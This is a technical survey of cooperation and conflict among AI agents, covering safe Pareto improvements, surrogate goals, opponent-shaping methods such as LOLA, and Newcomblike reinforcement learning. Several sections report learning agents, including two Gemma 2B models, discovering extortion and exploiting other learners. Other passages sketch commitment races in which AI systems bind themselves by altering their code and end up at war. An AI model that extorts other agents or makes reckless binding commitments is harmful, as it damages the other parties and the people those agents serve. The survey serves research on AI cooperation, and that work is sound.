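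Even players who want to be fair can disagree about what fairness requires. Suppose two people have $100 to divide, get nothing if they fail to agree, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, so the first receives about $66.67 and the second $33.33. If the first prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the second prefers the Nash solution, and each punishes anyone who demands more than their preferred solution allows, they will fight, because their claims add up to $116.67. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that adopt these two standards early on, meet many years later and end up at war.

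### Making conflict harmless

The remaining proposal reduces the harm from the disagreement without resolving it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. Which is better for them depends on how they would play Chicken, which may be unknown. But sometimes one game is better than another no matter how the players would play.

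Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, developed this idea for players who let representatives act for them. Let Γ be the original game and Π(Γ) the outcome when the representatives play it, which the players may be unable to predict. The players can restrict the representatives' actions and give them different payoffs to pursue, which produces a new game Γˢ. If *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s real payoff, then Γˢ is a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) on Γ if

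*u*ᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every player *i*, with certainty.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. A country with an army gets 5 against an unarmed one, which gets −5, so both raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war.

Under the SPI, each country forbids its representative to raise an army, provided the other country does the same, and tells the representative to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war.

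| | Result with armies | What the representatives pursue | Real result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both refrain** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference for the countries is that war, which gives each of them −3, is replaced by a harmless clash, which gives each of them 1. For example, if each representative demands the desert with probability 1/4, as in the symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries can see that neither of them can lose even if they don't know this probability.

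The representatives must keep treating the clash as a disaster. If they valued it at its real payoff of 1, demanding would be the dominant choice, so both would always demand. A country that would have got 2 under the old arrangement would then get only 1.

The argument assumes that the representatives ignore strictly dominated actions and play *isomorphic* games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale and starting point of each player's payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that names and context can influence how people choose between equilibria, and they leave such cases out. They also prove that the players can implement any SPI as a program equilibrium if the original game would give each of them at least their minimax value. For example, a country that submits a different instruction faces an army that demands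 the desert.

Ordinary Chicken has no unused actions like these. Every outcome except the crash already has the highest total payoff, 4, so neither driver can gain in those outcomes unless the other loses, even if they can pay each other. Improving only the crash would change the drivers' incentives.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by having the drivers sell a security to an outsider before they play and share the proceeds. The drivers first play Chicken with tokens, and agree beforehand what they will do for each result. If both tokens show "straight", the drivers actually swerve and give their combined payoff of 4 to the holder of the security, so each still gets 0 from the game. A buyer who expects the tokens to crash one time in four would pay up to 1 for the security, which would raise each driver's average from 1.5 to 2. The method works only if the drivers can transfer payoffs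 like money and the buyer cannot influence how they play.

### Which improvement to choose

A game can have several SPIs that favour different players, so the players still have to bargain over which one to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, allowing payments made SPIs much more common but tended to make choosing between them harder.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution with programs that renegotiate. Two assistants must choose one of three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different times, they don't meet and both get 0.

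Each program contains a default demand and a set of outcomes it would accept if the defaults conflict. Player 1's program can safely accept any outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1, because player 2 could have got that much by giving in completely. This set includes the first and third times, while player 2's includes the second and third. The sets overlap only at the third time, so the assistants meet then and get 1 each instead of 0.

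The general result gives each player a minimum payoff, equal to the lowest that player gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players never expect to lose by being willing to renegotiate up to this minimum, if they are certain that others will not punish them for it. They also prove that no higher payoff is guaranteed. In the example, tossing a coin between the first two times would have given each player 2 on average.

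In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni treats this as an answer to when agents would individually choose the same SPI, but only under assumptions that need more work. The proof assumes that the agents commit independently of each other. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but nobody has checked it in detail for cases where one agent commits first and tries to influence the other. Each agent must also be able to verify how the other's program would have acted in different circumstances.

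The assumption about punishment is also open to dispute. One of the 2024 algorithms offers its fallback too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. In the meeting example, an assistant that insists on its favourite time gets at least 1 from this fallback, which is all it would get by giving in. DiGiovanni expects a conditional offer to fix this, but has not yet confirmed it formally.

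A related problem is that agents that expect an SPI to soften any conflict might make larger demands from the start, much as an insured driver takes more risks. Others would then refuse to take part in the SPI. One possible requirement is that an agent's demand not depend on whether the other takes part. A stricter one is that the agent make the same demand it would have made had it known in advance that the other would not take part. An agent that always demands 60 percent, but would have demanded 50 percent with that knowledge, meets only the first requirement. Researchers have not settled which requirement is necessary.

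The answer could affect when agents need to act. Another kind of SPI gives an agent a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that it learns to care about so that threats will target it instead of what its owner values. This may work only if the agent adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitment, so committing early could rule out this remedy as well as start the conflict.

### Whether races are likely

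There are good reasons to doubt that capable agents would often get into such races. Committing helps an agent only if others give in, so there is little reason to try it against agents known for resisting threats. Threats and damaging fights are also fairly rare among people today. In the model of Chicken above, the extra crashes all come from commitments that neither driver sees in time. If each driver could see the other's commitment at once, the driver who had not yet committed would swerve.

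The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still claimed that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between commitments from turning into a disaster, but this is much weaker than claiming that no race would occur.

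Kokotajlo answers the comparison with people by pointing out that few humans can bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its code. Some AI systems might also be hard to retaliate against, or might not expect to meet anyone who would exploit a reputation for weakness. And people do make brutal threats when no authority restrains them. In response to the objection that intelligent agents would see the danger coming, Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought it through. Kokotajlo is still unsure whether the problem is a big one.

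DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely, because the systems or their developers might make crude commitments first. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then left no humans to approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal.

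## Learning agents that infer and influence each other's policies (2017–2026)

Most agents cannot read each other's code, so they have to infer each other's policies from their actions. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent plays a game many times and shifts its policy towards whatever has earned more reward. When two such agents train against each other, a change in one agent's policy changes what the other learns.

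### Why naive learners defect

A *naive learner* treats the other agent as a fixed part of its environment and makes whichever small change to its own policy would raise its payoff on that assumption.

Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability *q* in every round of a long Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 1 cooperates with probability *s* after player 2 has cooperated, and always defects after player 2 has defected. Player 1 therefore cooperates in a fraction *sq* of the rounds, and the average payoffs are

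player 1: 1 + 2*q* − *sq* = 1 + (2 − *s*)*q*

player 2: 1 + 2*sq* − *q* = 1 + (2*s* − 1)*q*.

Player 2 gains by cooperating more whenever *s* is above 1/2. But player 1 gains by lowering *s*, because if *q* stays fixed, player 1 loses a point each time it cooperates. Even if *s* starts at 1, so that player 1 copies player 2's last action, player 1 gradually stops rewarding cooperation. Once *s* falls below 1/2, player 2 learns to defect, and both end up with a payoff of 1. Player 1's mistake is to treat *q* as fixed, even though *s* determines whether *q* rises or falls.

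In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found the same result with richer policies. Each agent had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Naive learners averaged 1.02 over 50 runs, after adding 3 to the paper's payoffs to match the standard ones. The weight on the next round, *δ*, was 0.96, far above the 1/2 that cooperation requires, so a cooperative equilibrium existed, but the learners did not find it.

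### Differentiating through the opponent's next step

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule, LOLA, that takes the opponent's learning into account. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the numbers that specify the two policies, and let *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂) and *V*₂(*θ*₁, *θ*₂) be the players' expected payoffs. The gradient ∇₁*V*₁ gives the rate at which *V*₁ changes with each number in *θ*₁. A naive learner adds *α*∇₁*V*₁ to *θ*₁, where *α* is a small step size.

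A LOLA agent tries to raise the payoff it will have after the opponent's next naive step:

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where Δ*θ*₂ = *η*∇₂*V*₂(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

and *η* is the size of the opponent's step. For a small step, this payoff is approximately

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂) + (Δ*θ*₂)ᵀ∇₂*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂).

Player 1 now differentiates with respect to *θ*₁. The opponent's step depends on *θ*₁, because player 1's policy affects which changes pay off for the opponent. Foerster and colleagues keep this dependence and ignore the smaller effect of *θ*₁ on ∇₂*V*₁. The update is then

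*θ*₁ ← *θ*₁ + *α*[∇₁*V*₁ + *η*(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂].

The first term in the brackets is the naive gradient. In the second, ∇₂*V*₁ measures how much player 1 would benefit from each change in the opponent's policy, and ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how much player 1 can change the opponent's learning direction by changing its own policy.

In the example, *θ*₁ is *s* and *θ*₂ is *q*. The naive term is −*q*. Player 1 gains 2 − *s* points per unit of *q*. Player 2's incentive to cooperate is 2*s* − 1, so each unit of *s* adds 2 to it. The bracket is therefore −*q* + 2*η*(2 − *s*). If *s*, *q* and *η* are all 0.5, it equals −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so player 1 raises *s* and rewards cooperation more. If *η* is 0.1 and *s* and *q* are still 0.5, it equals −0.2 and player 1 lowers *s*, because player 2 learns too slowly for the added cooperation to make up for player 1's direct loss from raising *s*.

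Two LOLA agents averaged 1.94 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their behaviour matched tit for tat 81 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the average fell to 1.83. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two learning rules with each other, with these results in standard payoffs:

| | Naive learner | LOLA |
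|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| **LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

LOLA earns more than naive learning whichever learning rule the other agent uses. But these agents could see the exact parameters of each other's policies. In a harder game, two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. LOLA agents chose their own colour about 80 percent of the time when they had access to each other's policies, and about 60 percent when they had to estimate the policies from behaviour. Naive learners took both colours indiscriminately.

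LOLA also assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. Foerster and colleagues tested an agent that assumes its opponent uses LOLA, but it scored 1.83 against a LOLA agent, less than the 1.96 that a second LOLA agent would have scored. This agent's assumption is also false when it plays a copy of itself, and each further level of reasoning about the opponent needs higher derivatives, which are hard to estimate from play.

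### Extortion

If player 1 can teach player 2 to cooperate, it can also take a larger share of the gains from cooperation. If *s* is 5/7 in the example, player 1 gets 1 + (9/7)*q* and player 2 gets 1 + (3/7)*q*. Player 1's gain over mutual defection is therefore three times player 2's, whatever pattern player 2 cooperates in. Player 2 does best by cooperating every time, which gives it 10/7 (about 1.43) and player 1 16/7 (about 2.29).

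Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered the general class of such policies. They called them *zero-determinant* strategies, because they make a certain determinant equal zero, which forces a linear relation between the two average payoffs. An extortionate policy secures *χ* times the opponent's gain over mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, one way to do this is to set

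*s* = (*χ* + 2) / (2*χ* + 1).

When *χ* is 1, this is tit for tat. As *χ* grows, *s* falls towards 1/2 and the opponent's reward for cooperating shrinks towards zero. Nisan's third-order agent, which cooperated 51 percent as often as its opponent, made such a demand with a *χ* of about 75. The extortioner needs to remember only one round, and Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives the opponent no advantage.

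A player can fix the opponent's average payoff. If player 1 cooperates with probability 3/4 after player 2 cooperates and 1/4 after player 2 defects, player 2 averages 1.5 whatever it does.

Extortion works on an opponent that only moves towards higher payoffs. In ten simulations with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the extortioner demanded five times its opponent's gain, every opponent learned to cooperate fully and received 1.59, while the extortioner received 3.94. An opponent who realises that the extortioner might change its policy can hold out for a better offer by refusing to cooperate, though this hurts both. If the extortioner has fixed its policy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing achieves nothing. The extortioner therefore benefits from ignoring its opponent's response, as in a commitment race.

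Two extortioners, like two of Nisan's third-order agents, end up defecting against each other. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that extortionate strategies therefore don't last in an evolving population. They could survive by recognising one another and playing differently among themselves, but their opponents would evolve to defeat this recognition.

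Learning agents later discovered extortion on their own. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues trained an agent on a longer timescale than LOLA's. Each step of its training problem is a whole repeated game, after which the opponent updates its policy and the agent chooses its policy for the next game. The agent maximises its total payoff over 100 such steps. It learns from experience how the opponent will change, so it needs no assumption about the opponent's learning rule. It learned zero-determinant extortion against naive learners, and it also learned to exploit LOLA agents. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) compared three shaping methods in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and all three reached policies resembling extortion.

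### What a known learner can lose

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, studied how much an agent could gain by knowing its opponent's learning rule exactly, for some standard rules. One is *multiplicative weights*, under which a learner chooses each action with probability proportional to *e*^(*ηR*), where *R* is the total payoff the action would have earned so far.

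Suppose such a learner wins a point when two coins match and loses a point when they differ, and *η* is 0.1. It first shows heads half the time. If you show heads, neither side gains on average, but the learner now shows heads with probability 0.55. You then show tails and gain about 0.1 on average. This returns the learner to showing heads half the time, so you can repeat the two moves forever and gain about 0.05 a round on average, in a game that should be worth nothing to either player.

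The gain comes from the delay between updates. Assos and colleagues proved that the best plan against a learner that updates continuously in a zero-sum game is to play the same strategy throughout, and they gave an efficient algorithm for finding it. The total gain against such a learner is at most the natural logarithm of its number of actions, divided by *η*. With two actions and an *η* of 0.1, the limit is 6.9 points, however long the game lasts.

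Learners can lose much more when the game isn't zero-sum. In some repeated auctions, a seller can take almost all the value from a buyer who uses a standard learning algorithm. In some games, exploiting the learner earns more than the best fixed commitment would, and the margin grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But Assos and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best plan for exploiting a learner that always best-responds to the history of play. Their proof uses short games in which the planner must tell whether a perfect score is possible or the best possible score is at least one point lower. It leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could do nearly as well as the best plan over a long game.

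### Training against a detective

A LOLA agent looks only a step or so ahead, so an opponent that keeps learning for longer may exploit it. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) found this weakness in POLA, a refinement of LOLA from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). Its method trains the agent against an opponent, called the *detective*, that has already finished adapting.

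The detective's choices depend on the agent's policy as well as on the state of the game. In the coin game, it learns about the policy by simulating several short continuations of each move it could make, with the agent playing against random moves, and averaging the results for each move. Aghajohari and colleagues train the detective to maximise its own payoff against many slightly altered versions of the agent from earlier in training.

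They then train the agent to maximise its payoff against the detective. The agent's gradient has a second term, which measures how changing its policy would change the detective's actions. Like Column when Row could read Column's policy before moving, the agent has a reason to adopt a policy that rewards cooperation.

The agents learned tit for tat in a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the detective searched every possible sequence of its own moves. In the coin game, Aghajohari and colleagues tested their agents and POLA agents against a search program that approximates a best response. The program always cooperated with their agents, but it sometimes defected against POLA agents and gained by doing so. Against copies of themselves, their agents scored 0.33 and POLA agents scored 0.23, compared with 0.34 for full cooperation. Against an opponent that always defected, POLA agents lost less,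 scoring −0.03 while their agents scored −0.11.

Cooperation between copies of the agent depends on an extra part of training, in which the agent plays against itself and improves the result for both sides at once. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in symmetric games this is equivalent to sharing rewards, so the agents are no longer purely self-interested. Without this self-play, the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma defected in the first round and then copied their opponent. A best-responding opponent tolerates the first defection, but two such agents would defect against each other in every round. In the coin game, the agents trained without self-play resembled extortioners.

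### From extortion to cooperation

Purely self-interested agents can also learn to cooperate if they train with the right mixture of partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues first trained agents that could watch a naive opponent learn over many games. These agents learned to extort the opponent, even if they began by always defecting. When two of these agents then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate.

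The earlier example suggests why. If two agents each cooperate 5/7 as often as the other, neither ever cooperates and each gets 1. An agent that always cooperated with such an extortioner would get 1.43, so each agent's extortion gives the other a reason to cooperate more.

Agents that trained only with other shapers never escaped mutual defection. They could not see anyone respond to shaping, so they had no evidence that rewarding cooperation works. In a mixed group, extortion is more profitable than defection against naive learners, and cooperation is more profitable than extortion against other shapers. Permanent mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

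Meulemans and colleagues use the same account to explain LOLA's early success. When LOLA looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled opponent is still close to the real one, which is also a shaper. When it looks many steps ahead, the modeled opponent becomes a fully trained naive learner. The agent learns to extort that learner, so two such agents do poorly together. To check this, Meulemans and colleagues trained a new naive learner against a policy that LOLA had produced with 20 look-ahead steps, and the policy did extort it.

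### Working out who the partner is

These experiments still needed two kinds of agent, naive ones that learn quickly and shapers that learn slowly. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) combined the two in a single agent. Its agents are small neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma before each action. Training changes a network's weights only between games, but within a game the network can still change its behaviour in response to the history, which is called *in-context learning*.

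Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent. In the other half, its partner was a fixed policy with five probabilities of cooperating, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent had to infer which kind of partner it had from the partner's actions alone.

Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning, known as A2C. The other, which approximates an embedded Bayesian agent, first trained a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in 200,000 games between random fixed policies. Before each action, the agent used this network to imagine the next 15 rounds and estimate the value *Q* of each option. It then chose an action with probability proportional to

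*p* × *e*^(*βQ*),

where *p* is the probability that the network predicted for the action and *β* was 0.01. After every 20,000 games, Weis and colleagues retrained the network on all the games so far, and they repeated this 30 times.

Across ten runs, agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other. Removing the fixed policies led to mutual defection instead, and so did telling the agents at the start of each game who their partner was. An agent that already knows its partner has no need to adapt during the game, so its partner has no adaptation to shape.

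Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process one stage at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed policies. It learned to identify each policy within a game and move to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its readiness to adapt. In standard payoffs, the extortioner got about 1.9 a round with the prediction-based method and about 2.25 with A2C.
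3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and the updates between games then reinforced the change.

In the mixed group, the fixed policies keep the agents adaptable, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners. When both sides try to extort each other, they end up cooperating. Early in training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later in it.

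The third stage was less reliable with A2C. The extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they fell back into mutual defection. The games also had a fixed length of 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues consider this close enough to endless play for networks this small, but an agent that could count the rounds would have a reason to defect near the end.

### Language models

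Weis and colleagues expect their result to carry over to large language models, which also learn in context and train on varied material. They did not test one, and cooperation between language models is easy to misread. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models each played the Prisoner's Dilemma against themselves. When the actions were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated almost every time, even with different payoff values. When the actions were named "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed the two erratically. Most of the cooperation was therefore a response to the word "Cooperate" and not to anything the models had inferred about their partners.

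Training experiments give clearer evidence that one language model can influence another. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games and saw a running count of the outcomes across all of them.

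In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Two naive learners ended up with 1 each. A shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. This is harsher than Press and Dyson's extortion, in which the victim gains by cooperating, because here the victim could have had at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper first cooperated enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually cooperated less. The results were nearly the same when the opponent's actions had other labels, so the word "cooperate" doesn't explain them.

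In a game of Chicken where each driver lost 5 points in a crash, the shaper went straight early in training, which taught its opponent to swerve. The shaper averaged 2.98 points and its opponent 1.01. Two naive learners also settled into one driver swerving, but which one swerved varied from run to run.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also used the same method to produce cooperation, by raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Every run then ended in cooperation, and the naive learner's average payoff was 2.86 instead of 1. All of this shaping worked through updates to the opponent's weights, so it would not work on a model that no longer trains on its interactions. The agents could also output only one token per move, so they could not bargain, promise or threaten in words.

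## Environments that respond to the agent's own policy (2021–2025)

An environment can respond to an agent's policy without being a player with goals of its own. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how cautiously to drive. Each day the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random. Other drivers can't tell which, so they treat it the same way every day, and the car learns that careful driving is worth the extra time. Once many such cars are on the road, people learn that the cars rarely take risks, and start cutting them off. Careful driving then takes much longer and loses some of its safety benefit.

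Bell and colleagues let the environment respond to the policy in any way. They don't model the other drivers as game-theoretic players who choose best responses, because people often don't reason rationally about rare disasters such as crashes and have only a rough idea of how the car drives.

### Newcomblike decision processes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. An agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, and the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on *s* and *a*. A *Newcomblike decision process* also lets them depend on the agent's policy *π*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a discount factor, and two random functions:

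*T*(*s*, *a*, *π*), which gives the next state *s*′

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′, *π*), which gives the reward.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which J. V. Howard compared to the position of his slow program. In Bell and colleagues' version, the agent takes only the closed box with probability *p* and otherwise takes both boxes. The predictor knows *p* but not which action the agent will draw, and puts 10 in the closed box with probability *p*. The other box always contains 5. The expected rewards are

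closed box only: 10*p*

both boxes: 10*p* + 5

the policy as a whole: *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*.

Always taking only the closed box is the best policy, and it earns 10. Yet for any fixed *p*, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the closed one.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure when the other player draws an action from the same policy. If each player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p*, defecting has 1 + 2*p*, and the policy has 1 + *p*.

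### Where learners settle

*Value-based* learners estimate each action's reward and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, whatever its current policy, such a learner finds that taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. It therefore takes both boxes more and more often, and its reward falls towards 5.

Bell and colleagues describe the general pattern with an idea from philosophy. A policy *π* is *ratifiable* if every action it uses is optimal given how the environment responds to *π*. Formally, *π* gives positive probability in state *s* only to actions *a* that maximise *q*_π(*a* | *s*), the expected discounted reward from taking *a* in *s* and then following *π*, with the environment responding to *π* throughout.

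Always taking both boxes is ratifiable because the closed box is then empty, so taking both earns 5 and taking one earns 0. Always taking one box is not, because the closed box is then full and taking both would earn 15 instead of 10.

Their main theorem is that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy. The theorem requires that the learner choose its highest-valued action with probability approaching 1, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Several standard algorithms, including Q-learning, meet the second condition if they keep exploring, use suitable learning rates, and are in an environment whose response changes continuously with the policy. The proof is by contradiction: if the learner settled on a policy that used an inferior action, its estimates would eventually rank that action lower, and the learner would move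 away from the policy.

In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium. A value-based learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore settle only on defection. In Chicken, it can settle only on swerving half the time, for an average payoff of 1.5, although two drivers who always swerve would get 2 each.

This result need not hold for a learner that stops trying some actions. Its policy only has to meet the weaker condition that all the actions it still uses are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action in a given state meets this condition, including one that always takes only the closed box. The learner could therefore stay with the better policy in Newcomb's problem because it no longer observes what taking both boxes would earn.

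### Learners that never settle

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In the puzzle "Death in Damascus", you must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death predicts your policy and goes to each city with the same probability as you. You get 10 if you avoid Death and 0 otherwise. If you go to Damascus with probability *d*, your average payoff is 20*d*(1 − *d*), which is highest when *d* is 1/2. In this puzzle, the best policy is also the only ratifiable one.

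An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimated value except for a small fraction ε of the time. Its policy always strongly favours one city, so it can't converge to an even split. The learner could spend half its days in each city and still meet Death almost every day, because Death responds to each day's policy.

A *softmax* learner can mix more evenly. It chooses each action with probability proportional to *e*^(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is its estimate of the action's value and *T* is a temperature that falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of the puzzle in which an agent that meets Death in Aleppo still gets a reward of 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found it if the temperature fell slowly enough.

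But they also constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. A softmax learner whose policy is close to this one tends to move away from it, and they proved that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

Something similar seems to happen in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, if a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw, but the learner finds that paper beats rock, then that scissors beat paper, and so on. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner kept switching between the moves, staying with each for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner converges in this game.

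These failures occur because the learner estimates the value of actions, while the environment responds to its policy. If it estimated the value of whole policies instead, it would find that one-boxing policies earn more. Bell and colleagues say this would avoid the problem in principle, but they leave open how practical it is.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that plans ahead needs to know its environment to choose a policy, but the environment depends on the policy it chooses. Appel's *Confusions re* notes that uncertainty breaks this circularity in practice, because an agent that doesn't know its environment can choose a policy that does well across a mixture of simple possibilities.

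*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that reason about such mixtures and include themselves in what they predict. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which the paper calls *decoupled*, has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. An *embedded* Bayesian agent has beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which contains both a policy for the agent and an environment, including any other agents. It doesn't know in advance which policy it has, so it predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

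Let *w*(*λ* | *h*) be the probability that the agent gives to universe *λ* after a history *h* of actions and observations. When it considers an action *a*, it updates on that action as it would on any other evidence:

*w*(*λ* | *h*, *a*) is proportional to *w*(*λ* | *h*) × *λ*(*a* | *h*),

where *λ*(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the agent takes this action in universe *λ*. Universes in which it would probably take *a* gain weight. The agent uses the new weights to predict what will follow, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This is a form of *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken.

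### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

Suppose the agent believes with probability *c* that the other player is an exact copy of itself. Otherwise, the other player is an unrelated agent who cooperates with probability *x*. Under both hypotheses the agent is equally unsure of its own policy, so its choice doesn't change *c*. It does change what a copy can be expected to do. The expected payoffs are

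cooperating: 2[*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*] = 2*c* + 2(1 − *c*)*x*

defecting: 1 + 2(1 − *c*)*x*.

The difference is 2*c* − 1, so the agent cooperates if *c* is above 1/2. If it is certain that it faces a copy, it compares 2 with 1.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by its effects. The agent's choice does not affect the other player's, so a causal reasoner uses the same probability *q* that the other player cooperates for both options. Its expected payoff is 2*q* from cooperating and 1 + 2*q* from defecting, so it defects, even against a known copy.

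Embedded agents can also discover that they are alike. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents who play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so that neither has any fear of retaliation. Each starts with probability *α* that the other is a copy. Let *m* be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection,

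*c* = *α* / [*α* + (1 − *α*)*m*].

If *α* is 0.2, both agents defect at first, because *m* starts at 1 and *c* at 0.2. Each round in which their actions match raises *c*, because copies always act alike and unrelated agents do so only by coincidence. Once *m* falls below 1/4, *c* exceeds 1/2 and both cooperate from then on. But if policies that always defect against a defector have a prior probability of 1/4 or more, *m* never falls below 1/4 and both agents defect forever.

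A decoupled agent can also come to cooperate, but by making a causal mistake. If one of the environments it considers is a machine that copies its current action, then after enough matching rounds it cooperates because it believes that its choice causes the other agent's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the embedded agent has the better justification, since it is easier to defend a high prior probability for "the other agent is like me" than for an imaginary copying machine.

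### Similarity and simple hypotheses

Exact copies are an extreme case. Two AI systems might share a base model, or two agents might independently arrive at the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues call this *functional similarity*. They measure it by how much more probable a policy *π* and an environment *ν* are together than they would be if the agent's beliefs about them were independent:

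*S* = log [*w*(*π*, *ν*) / (*w*(*π*)*w*(*ν*))].

For example, suppose each player has one of two equally likely policies. If the players are certain to be copies, each matching pair has probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 for independent players, so *S* is 1 bit. If the players are independent, *S* is 0. In this theory, the agents infer their similarity from everything they observe, whereas some methods give them a single similarity score.

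The agents' prior beliefs favour simple hypotheses. A universe whose shortest description is *K* bits long gets a weight of about 2^(−*K*). Describing two unrelated policies of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, but if the second is a copy of the first, it takes only about 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always connects the agent's policy with its environment, whatever programming language the descriptions use, and that *S* can be arbitrarily large for some pairs.

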